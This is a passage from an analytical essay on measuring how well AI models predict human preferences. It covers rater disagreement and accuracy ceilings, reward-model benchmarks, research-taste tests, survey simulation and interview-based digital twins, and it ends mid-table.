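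Baig and colleagues show how much the selection of questions matters. Two researchers' first impressions agreed only slightly more often than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers marked as strongly confident after discussion, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons at that stage. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores, and adding pairs of proposals written for different prompts, gave the final benchmark its 77%. This selection makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but it removes many of the cases that divide experts, so a model that reached 77% would still be untested on them.

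Professionals can also disagree on matters of taste. For *TASTE*, an unrelated dataset with the same name, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to rank AI-generated designs, and five designers judged each set. The designers agreed about as much as ordinary people do about sushi and movies, and much less than people do about the quality of AI-generated photos. The estimated ceiling for a single designer was 74%.

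### When people really differ

Researchers have to ask the same people again to find out whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from taste. If it comes from mistakes, people will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, but if it comes from taste, they will mostly repeat their own answers.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) explains why the ceiling on accuracy depends on whether a model has information about the individual user. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a model without that information can please at most 51% of them, while a model that tailors its answers to each user might please everyone.

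More generally, let z be the probability that a given person prefers the first answer. Without knowing the person, a model has to make the same prediction for everyone, so its best possible accuracy is the larger of z's average and one minus that average. If the model knows the person, it can predict each person's more likely choice. Its best possible accuracy is then the larger of z and 1 − z, averaged across people, which is never lower. If half the population has z = 0.9 and half has z = 0.2, the average z is 0.55, so the best possible accuracy is 55% without knowing the person and (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 85% with that knowledge. The remaining 15% of predictions are wrong because people are inconsistent.

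*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of this kind in moral choices. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and answered some of the cases repeatedly in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one case, one patient would gain 20 years of life from the transplant, while the other would gain only 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. The responses split 53% to 47%, yet individuals made their own usual choice 86% of the time. A model given no information about the person could be right about 53% of the time, while one given the person's usual choice could reach about 86%.

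People are less consistent about chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged 75 pairs of answers to their own queries after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally found one answer much better and 59% when they had found it only slightly better.

If each choice independently reflects a settled preference plus occasional mistakes, the ceiling formula also applies to one person's two answers. An agreement rate of 68% gives p = 0.80, so a model that predicted the person's settled preference perfectly would match a single choice about 80% of the time. This estimate is very rough because, with 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the retest rate runs from about 57% to 77%. The interval would be wider if it accounted for the comparisons coming from only ten people.

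The two studies measure consistency differently. Two randomly chosen answers by the same person to the same divisive kidney case would match about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the chatbot answers. So taste seems to explain much of the disagreement about kidneys, while people's inconsistency may explain more of the disagreement about chatbots. However, the studies involved different people and tasks, and inconsistency isn't always a mistake. Boerstler and colleagues found signs that participants changed how they weighed the patients' characteristics between sessions.

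Raters sometimes disagree because the user's request is unclear. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most disagreements in the preference datasets they examined came from factors such as vague requests or differences in style, rather than simple noise. If a user asks for "a short summary", one rater may expect a sentence and another a page. A model could avoid much of this disagreement by asking the user what they meant.

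For personalization, the best judge is the person the answer is for. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that even trained annotators agree only moderately on how well an answer suits somebody else. Knowing what the person cares about can help a lot. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model given each user's criteria picked the right answer at least 97.8% of the time, while the best reward model, which had to infer them, scored 76%. The benchmark treats those criteria as ground truth, so the near-perfect score doesn't show that real users would be equally consistent.

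People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare routes taken by a simulated vehicle. People could prefer the route that had collected more points so far or the one that reflected better decisions. Training them to use one of these standards, or showing them the relevant numbers, moved their choices close to that standard. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in only some settings. A preference threshold should therefore specify the question and the instructions as well as the people being asked.

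### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1% of its decisions and the errors are independent. The chance that it makes none in 100 decisions is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 decisions.

An attacker who can try many times can succeed even with a low success rate, but repetition makes P harder to reach. When an assistant makes many decisions, a single failure may do lasting damage, so even a high success rate may not be enough.

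Showing that serious errors are rare also takes many tests. A model would have to make about 6,000 decisions without a serious error before testers could be 95% confident that its serious error rate was below 0.05%. The benchmark from Baig and colleagues has 92 pairs, and the study of chatbot memory kept 821 judgments. Datasets of this size can measure average accuracy, but not the rare failures that matter most to someone handing over control of a bank account.

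Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Strimling and colleagues found that models tended to misjudge the same scenarios in the same direction. For example, all four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies. Such shared errors make it less useful to have one model check another. Errors could also be concentrated among certain users. In an extreme case, a model might get every decision wrong for 1% of users and none wrong for the rest. A randomly chosen user would then have a 1% chance of seeing an error in 100 decisions, rather than the 63% chance if errors were independent, but each affected user would see 100 errors.

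Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, so choosing the less preferred of two emails counts as much as sending money to the wrong person. A model can reduce serious errors without getting better at prediction if it flags doubtful cases and asks the user. Suppose 90% of its serious errors fall among the flagged decisions, and the user settles those correctly. A serious error rate of 1% would then drop to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one serious error in 100 decisions would drop from 63% to about 10%.

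A usable definition of P for a particular use therefore has to fix three things before testing begins:

- The target, the people whose choices count, and the way researchers ask them.
- How far the model's score must move from guessing toward the human ceiling. Matching people as often as they match each other is a fairly low standard. In the example with 65% agreement, it is only a little over halfway.
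- The highest acceptable rate of serious errors, counting only those that remain after the model has had a chance to ask.

The test should use people's actual choices, not a model's explanations of them. In *Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models Through Discriminator-Critique Gap*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that larger models were better at identifying the values in their own answers, while models of all sizes scored highly at explaining them. The researchers took this as a sign that models might produce plausible explanations without understanding. The result is only suggestive because the reference answers came from GPT-4, not people, but it is a good reason not to count fluent explanations as evidence that a model has crossed P.

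### Does safety need only a rough model?

Someone worried mainly about catastrophes could object that most of this precision is unnecessary. To avoid taking part in a massacre, an AI system needs to know that people don't want to be killed, but it doesn't need to know which email a user would like better. Belrose and Pope's claim that values are simple is most plausible for preferences like not wanting to be killed, which people barely disagree about.

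The kidney study offers some support. In its three clearest cases, more than 99% of responses favored the same patient, and individuals repeated their own choice at least 99% of the time, so the ceiling for cases like these is close to 100%. In 2024, models already chose the common-sense answer to clear moral questions. If P requires only that AI can recognize acts that almost everyone considers gravely wrong, AI may well have crossed it before the harm thresholds, in which case there is no interval.

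This objection is persuasive about how much knowledge a model needs, but the model must still be reliable. A model that misses one grave harm in a hundred is dangerous if it makes thousands of decisions. Some grave questions are also unclear. The kidney case that split people 53% to 47% was about who gets a scarce chance at a longer life, and a rough model of widely shared values isn't enough to decide it.

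A threshold for grave harms should therefore be dated separately from thresholds for predicting raters or individuals. It can leave out matters of taste and cover only acts that nearly everyone rejects, but it must allow far fewer errors than a threshold for choosing between emails. For grave decisions that divide people, the target is considered judgment on contested questions, where the evidence that AI can predict people is weakest.

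## Measuring reward models against human choices

One of the easiest predictions about people to test is which of two answers a typical rater will choose. AI companies need reward models to train their assistants, so they and university researchers have built large sets of comparisons to train and test these models.

### Accuracy and loss

Under the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, a reward model that scores answer A 1.5 points above answer B predicts that people will choose A with probability

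1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82.

Researchers test a reward model on held-out pairs, which are comparisons that weren't used to train it. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Random guessing would average 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a correct ranking counts the same whether the scores differ by 0.1 or by 5.

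A second measure, the loss, takes the model's confidence into account. For each pair, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. A model that always assigns 50% to each response has a loss of 0.69.

Accuracy and average log loss can give different results when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. A model that favors A is right 60% of the time, however confident it is. If it gives A a probability of 60%, its average loss is 0.67. If it gives A 88%, its average loss is 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%. A model that becomes overconfident without learning anything new about people will therefore have a higher loss but the same accuracy.

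### Right answers and recorded tastes

Some tests of reward models use math, science or coding questions with known answers, and check whether the model scores correct responses above incorrect ones. Others check whether it scores the response a person preferred above the alternative. The best-known source of these preferences is Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models and vote for the better one. A perfect reward model could score 100% on the first kind of test, but disagreement between people limits its score on the second.

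In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models, eight from 2024 and two of their own, on both kinds. The models scored between 84% and 95% on RewardBench, a widely used test covering chat, reasoning and safety, but only between 59% and 65% on Arena votes. The table shows four of the models, with their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | Size | RewardBench | RM-Bench Hard | Arena votes |
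|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM | 70 | 95.1% | 54.0% | 64.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma | 27 | 94.3% | 42.1% | 63.6% |
| Athene-RM | 8 | 84.8% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| WildReward | 8 | 86.0% | 69.7% | 62.5% |

RewardBench scores are a poor guide to which reward models will do well on Arena votes. Of the ten models, Athene-RM had the second-lowest RewardBench score but the highest score on Arena votes, slightly ahead of two models almost nine times its size.

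RM-Bench Hard tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer when superficial cues such as length and formatting favor the wrong one. The Skywork model did worse than guessing. Across all ten models, scores on this test correlate negatively with scores on Arena votes (about −0.45). Ten models are too few to rely on, but one would expect this pattern if Arena voters reward attractive formatting.

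Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on users' follow-up messages in ordinary chatbot conversations instead of on paired comparisons. In a sample, 82% of these messages contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users also complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request, so the researchers corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of 186,000 examples.

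That small correction raised the share of test pairs in which the smaller WildReward model favored a justified refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, it lowered the share of pairs in which the model favored the helpful answer from 97% to 72%. The uncorrected model arguably better predicted what users liked, but the corrected one is closer to what its developers thought users should accept. A safety benchmark counts only agreement with that developer standard as accurate.

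### Fifteen million forum votes

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, which makes it hard to find out what happens when reward models get much more data. In *WorldPM* (May 2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using votes that people had already cast on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained language models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on 12 test sets during training.

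The results depended on the kind of test:

- In three adversarial sets, one answer contains a planted error, misses the point or leaves something out. Loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size, roughly as a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same fraction.
- Six objective sets cover math, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72-billion model improved on all six.
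- Three subjective sets record Arena votes, ratings by trained annotators, and preferences labeled by GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling, or even rose, for every model. The smallest model differed clearly from the other two, but the 7-billion and 72-billion models did about equally well.

The GPT-4 labels are only indirect evidence about people, which leaves two subjective sets that measure human preferences directly.

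After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. If so, the change didn't visibly improve its results on the subjective sets.

Wang and colleagues also trained the finished models further on existing sets of comparisons. The next table shows accuracy after training on the largest set, which has about 800,000 comparisons. All the figures are adjusted for style.

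| Test | 7 billion | 72 billion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 66.8% | 68.9% | 2 |
| Math (MATH) | 80.2% | 83.0% | 3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62.4% | 65.4% | 3 |
| Coding (MBPP-Plus) | 76.8% | 82.4% | 6 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 57.6% | 63.8% | 6 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 70.3% | 79.3% | 9 |

So size does help with taste after this further training, though it helps less than on the tests with right answers.

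### Is style the reason?

Wang and colleagues think the subjective results are flat because raters favor longer, richer answers while bigger and better-trained models become more neutral about style. The claim about models is well supported. Early in training, a model agreed with voters on 82% of the forum pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. As training continued, its accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose on the second. The link between an answer's length and the model's choice also weakened.

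To test the first half, the researchers measured each answer's length and counted its lists, headers and bold passages. They combined these with the reward model's scores, using the weights that best predicted the raters' choices. If a mismatch over style explained the flat results, the loss should now have fallen as training went on.

Adjusting for style made a large difference for Arena votes and GPT-4 labels. With it, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the GPT-4 labels. More training data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question. The adjustment barely changed the results for the trained annotators, where the loss had been just as flat. Style therefore seems to explain part of why a bigger model looked no better on crowd votes, but not why extra data failed to help.

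Growing overconfidence, another possible explanation, probably didn't hide a real improvement. It could have affected the results because the researchers measured loss rather than accuracy, but fitting the weights also rescales the scores, which removes most overconfidence. A real improvement would then have appeared in the rescaled loss.

Noise among the raters is harder to dismiss because it limits accuracy, so a 2-point gain may matter more than it seems. If Arena voters agreed with each other 65% of the time, like the raters in the earlier example, the highest possible accuracy would be about 77%, and going from 66.8% to 68.9% would close about a fifth of the gap to that limit. The 3-point gain in math closes only about a seventh of the gap to 100%. The 65% is an assumption, and a different rate would change the comparison.

 

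Noise can't fully explain the flat results, because a model at the ceiling couldn't improve with any training. The 72-billion-parameter model matched 66.7% of Arena votes after further training on about 7,000 comparisons, and 68.9% after further training on the set of 800,000. The ceiling must therefore be at least about 69%, and the flat results began below it.

The remaining possible explanation is narrow training data. All 15 million pairs came from Stack Exchange, where people mostly want a technical problem solved, while Arena users make many kinds of requests. Performance on the subjective sets levelled off after about 3 million pairs, which suggests that the later votes added no information about what chatbot users prefer. Further training on comparisons of chatbot answers did improve performance.

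A lack of topic variety doesn't seem to explain the forum votes' shortfall. In a smaller experiment with 800,000 pairs from each source, a model trained only on Stack Exchange's math board matched 62.9% of Arena votes, and one trained on the whole network matched 62.8%. Reddit covers far more subjects, but a model trained on it matched only 55.1%. A general sense of what makes a good answer apparently transfers well from almost any careful community, and a model learns it fairly early. The forum votes lack information about the particular people whose votes make up the test.

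Peng and colleagues found that, with the amount of data held constant, their reward models did better when the data came from ten times as many users. However, they measured this on a mostly factual benchmark, so the result doesn't show that a wider range of users improves predictions of taste.

The explanation that best fits these results is narrow training data, with smaller contributions from style and noise. Wang and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of votes from one community and tested them on other people's preferences, so their results don't rule out that predictions of taste could improve with scale. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with millions of votes from chatbot users.

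### Does it help to reason first?

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and immediately outputs a score. In a newer approach, a language model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This is clearly useful when the answer is a calculation, because the model can redo the working. Matters of taste have no working to redo, but reasoning might still help the model notice what a particular rater would care about.

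*WorldPM* contains a hint that reasoning changes what a judge rewards. Wang and colleagues had their models pick the best of 256 answers to each question, then had AI judges rate the picks on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, the picks kept improving until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, the largest model did best after only 0.6 million pairs. The Arena Hard judge reasons first and is also told to value concise answers, while the Alpaca Eval judge doesn't reason first and has no such instruction. Because the judges differ in both ways, we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

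*TASTE* gives a more direct test using research proposals, though with general language models rather than purpose-built reward models. Baig and colleagues varied how much each model reasoned before choosing a proposal, and measured how often its choice matched an experienced safety researcher's preference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. In a harder version, where it scored one proposal at a time, it improved from 46% to 58%. No other model clearly improved in both versions.

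Reasoning also led models to wrong choices. The researchers were told not to judge a proposal by how well it answered the question that had inspired it, and the models saw the same instructions. When two proposals shared a question, the models still based their choice mainly on that question in 42% of their written justifications. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, but the test used only 18 pairs, so each model got about three more pairs right on average.

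More reasoning may still help. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Fable 5 used very few tokens and had no web search, which is very different from how a researcher would check whether an idea is new. The only evidence so far that reasoning improves predictions of taste is that one model got 11 more pairs right out of 92.

### What 92 pairs can show

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged by ten safety researchers. The label for each pair comes from a single researcher. The 77% estimate for humans comes from comparing these labels with the scores of colleagues who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher.

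Fable 5 scored 60%, the best result among 19 models, which averaged 52%. Newer models did no better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%.

With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, scored right at the upper edge of that range. If all 19 had guessed independently at random, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is about one in two. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that any model has learned to predict these researchers' choices better than chance.

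The results are better evidence of whether models match the researchers. If the pairs were independent, a model that truly agreed with the labels 77% of the time would have well under a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 60% or less. But the pairs aren't independent, because all 92 are drawn from only 50 proposals, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. Removing the four proposals that appear in ten pairs each leaves 52 pairs, on which the human estimate drops to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. Chance could easily produce an 8-point gap on so few pairs. The typical model scored close to 50%, and that shortfall is much harder to attribute to chance.

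These scores cannot be used to rank the models. Distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 65% would take roughly 1,500 pairs. Small changes in the prompt also moved scores by more than most models differed from each other. When Baig and colleagues asked Opus 5 to give its own opinion instead of predicting the researcher's, its score rose from 51% to 62%. Adding examples of the researchers' past judgments raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%.

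Some of the failure seems to occur because models give too little weight to qualities they can recognize. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more important and easier to carry out. The models' novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51). But the models' own choices were almost unrelated to novelty and instead followed importance, which barely correlated with the researchers' preferences. Training on a few thousand such judgments might correct this quickly, so a low score from a model that has only been given instructions is weak evidence that P is far away.

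Tests that score research by its outcomes give very different results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, progress was much slower, with a doubling time of 14.6 months and no sign of speeding up.

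Designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

A model could thus become an excellent judge of research while still favoring different proposals than researchers do. Because P concerns what people prefer, a model that chooses better experiments than the experts would still fall short of it if it couldn't predict the experts' choices. Someone who wants good research might not mind this shortfall.

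## Measuring prediction of opinions and of individual people

Researchers can also use surveys to test how well AI predicts the opinions of groups and individuals. For a group, they describe the group to a model, give it a survey question, and compare its estimate with the real results. For an individual, they give the model some of the person's answers, or an interview with them, and check whether it can predict the person's other survey answers.

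OpinionQA, a 2023 collection of about 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, became a widely used test of how well language models predict the opinions of groups. Models at the time tended to reflect the opinions of wealthy and educated Americans and to give stereotyped predictions for others. Later tests cover more countries and more kinds of questions, and score the predictions more carefully.

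### Scoring a predicted spread of answers

When a model predicts how a city's residents will answer a survey about a fare rise, one measure of its error is the total variation distance. This is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the survey. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares for each option.

| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Support | Strongly support | Distance | Score |
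|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 45% | 30% | 20% | 5% | | |
| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25 points | 0 |
| Model's prediction | 35% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 60 |
| Everyone gives the top answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55 points | −120 |

The last column follows the formula from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*:

score = 100 × (1 − prediction's distance / even split's distance).

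A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same share scores 0. The model in the example scores 100 × (1 − 10/25) = 60. The prediction in the last row correctly identifies the most common answer but scores far below zero because it leaves no room for disagreement. (SimBench itself divides by the average distance for a whole dataset, because an evenly divided question would otherwise mean dividing by zero.)

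This measure ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "strongly oppose" for "oppose" counts as much as mistaking it for "strongly support". Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. They estimate a floor for this distance by repeatedly resampling the real respondents and measuring how much the results change by chance. Even an excellent model can't be expected to get much closer than that.

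### Do larger models predict groups better?

Larger models usually predict people's responses better. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets covering opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Within each family of models, scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by the same factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest, with 40.8 out of 100, and ten models did worse than predicting an even split among the answer options. Reasoning before answering didn't help, and lowered Claude's score to 39.5.

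Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested the effect of computing power more directly, using 85 small models with the same design and training text but computing budgets ranging from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The error on World Values Survey questions fell steadily as the budget grew.

The researchers also compared 35 larger open-weight models. A model's general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well it predicted Canadians' answers, but only about 6% for Pakistanis and 8% for people in Myanmar. The relationship was stronger for places whose largest cities appear more often in web text. Improving models' general ability may therefore improve predictions much less for populations that write little of the English-language internet.

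Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much computing could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero, which seems too optimistic. The calculation assumes that every tenfold increase in computing removes the same amount of error. If each increase instead removes the same fraction, as in the power law the paper uses to introduce its method, the error shrinks but never reaches zero. Some groups also had as few as 30 respondents per question, so chance alone would keep the measured error above zero.

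Training on survey results can matter more than model size. Suh and colleagues trained four models on 3,229 Pew questions, with the answers of 22 American groups, and tested them on OpinionQA. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models, and lower values are better.

| | Prompted only | Trained on survey results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.138 | 0.094 |
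| Even split | 0.178 | |
| Floor from resampling people | 0.031 | |

After training, the small model did better than the untrained model ten times its size. The large model had closed about 27% of the gap between an even split and the floor before training, and about 57% after. Predictions improved for all 22 groups, and also for age groups that the training data had left out. Training on a quarter of the data gave roughly three quarters of the improvement. The researchers estimate that a dataset 25 times as large would reduce one model's error to 0.07, still more than twice the floor.

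Larger models aren't always better at imitating people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) scored twelve models on how well they imitate ordinary people's attitudes and behavior around online security. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, came first with about 64 points, and GPT-4.1 came last with about 50. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family. This may be because people take shortcuts and make poor decisions about passwords, while more capable models tend to reason their way to the sensible choice.

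### The hardest groups and questions

Models predict the opinions of groups defined by religiosity or politics less accurately than those of groups defined by age or gender. Hu and colleagues compared scores for the general population with scores for specific groups on the same questions. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious their members are, 5.0 for political affiliation, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. These drops are probably close to worst cases, because the researchers picked questions on which groups differ a lot.

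Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes. They did worse when people had to choose between gambles or resolve moral dilemmas. They did worst on manipulative attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and ratings of jokes, where even leading models were often less accurate than a guess that divided answers evenly among the options. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be well-behaved assistants makes it harder for them to imitate people who hold unpleasant or unusual views.

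A city that used such a model to forecast reactions to a new policy might therefore get a reasonably accurate estimate for women under 50 and a poor one for its most devout residents. It would struggle to tell which estimates were unreliable without surveying residents.

### How assistant training narrows the range

A base model has only learned to predict text. The further training that turns it into an assistant teaches it to find one good response, which prepares it poorly to describe a population in which several responses are common.

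Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their assistant versions. On questions where people mostly agree, assistant training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divided questions the assistants did worse than the base models. The researchers estimate that better instruction-following added about 6.5 points overall and the narrower range of answers took away about 1.7, so the training improved predictions on average. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the next word but had the assistants write out percentages.

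The way a model is asked also makes a large difference. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, put 84 political questions to GPT-4o-mini. They either had it play a member of a group 20 times and tallied the answers, or asked it once to estimate the percentages for the group. The direct estimates were closer to the real survey in 77% of cases. The simulated members agreed with each other far too much, and the error in their spread was about ten times as large as in the direct estimates. A model may therefore estimate a group's division of opinion fairly well even when its simulations of individual members don't reproduce it.

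Two projects trained models specifically to imitate people. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that a model with only 8 billion parameters came first or tied for first on 8 of 23 simulation tasks, more than any single frontier model. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained partly on artificial respondents whose answers matched the averages and spreads in published experiments.

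Chiron's main advantage was in predicting the size of experimental effects. Psychologists usually calculate effect size by dividing the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation within the groups. If a message shifts opinion by half a point and answers have a standard deviation of one point, the effect is 0.5. If a model predicts the same shift but a standard deviation of only a quarter of a point, the effect becomes 2. On 25 effects from studies it had not trained on, Chiron was off by 0.22 on average, while GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were off by 1.25 to 3.9. Current assistants can clearly simulate people better than they do by default, and developers could probably restore much of the missing variation in their answers if they wanted to.

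### Comparing models with old surveys and national averages

An even split is an easy baseline to beat. A pollster estimating what young Norwegians think would at least start from the national result, and might adjust it for how much they usually differ from other Norwegians.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) made this comparison in November. Imam gave all the language models the national result and asked them to predict how a particular group differed from it. On recent opinion surveys, the simple demographic adjustment misplaced 6.8% of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 misplaced 6.1%, the same as a smaller model that Imam had trained on European statistics. The demographic adjustment predicted the direction of group differences correctly 77% of the time, compared with 79% to 84% for the language models.

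For questions that pollsters ask repeatedly, old data predicts answers almost as well as frontier models do. On one set made up mostly of such questions, reapplying a group's last known difference from the national result misplaced about 4.1% of answers, compared with 3.7% to 3.9% for the frontier models. These models were more useful on new questions, where Opus 5.5 misplaced 3.3% of answers and Imam's own model misplaced 4.7%. The demographic adjustment misplaced about 5.1% on a larger set of similar questions.

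Imam founded the company that sells the smaller model and hasn't disclosed its data sources, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results. The finding that rival models do better on new questions is more credible because it goes against Imam's commercial interest. However, some of the surveys may have been in the frontier models' training data, which would inflate their scores. So far, the models seem to improve on a good conventional estimate, though most of the accuracy comes from already knowing the national result.

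### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

The best-known attempt to predict individuals began in 2024, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys as that person. The simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic information, such as age and sex, reached about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).

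The researchers have since rerun the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and added stronger baselines. The revised paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), reports raw accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which has long been run in the United States. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures. One divides accuracy by people's own consistency. The other measures how far each method gets from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer toward that consistency.

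| Method | Raw accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Decision trees, no language model | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
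| Smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer earns an adjusted score of 75% without using any information about individuals. Simulations based on demographics scored almost no higher, but those based on the interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency.

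Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, did equally well. They used each person's demographics and other survey answers, and learned from how other participants had answered the same question. Unlike decision trees, a language model can attempt a question nobody has asked before. A company that already has a thousand people's answers to a question doesn't need a frontier model to guess the next person's.

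Interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in economic games, in which participants decided how to share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices were off by 0.27 with demographics alone and by 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Compared with the participants, the simulations behaved more like textbook players trying to maximize their earnings. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants an AI system to act for a person, since acting involves choices with consequences and not just opinions.

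### How a high score can hide a low correlation

Researchers often measure accuracy by how close a prediction is to a person's actual answer, rather than by whether it matches exactly. Suppose people rate their trust in banks from 1 to 7. Half answer 4, a quarter answer 3 and a quarter answer 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is off by half a point on average. The scale spans six points, so the model's accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6, or about 92%. If people's own answers change by 0.4 points on average when researchers ask again, their consistency is about 93%. Dividing the model's accuracy by this consistency gives an adjusted score of about 98%.

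Yet the model makes the same prediction for everyone, so it can't tell any two people apart, and its correlation with the real answers across people is zero. Dividing a model's score by people's consistency corrects for their unreliability but doesn't remove the credit the model gets for predicting the average answer.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), from a Columbia University group that includes Olivier Toubia, found much the same pattern in real data. Each digital twin is a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, politics, money and reasoning. An earlier study of these twins reported 72% accuracy, or 88% after adjustment, but did not compare them with simpler methods. The Columbia researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article,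 and had the twins answer too.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |
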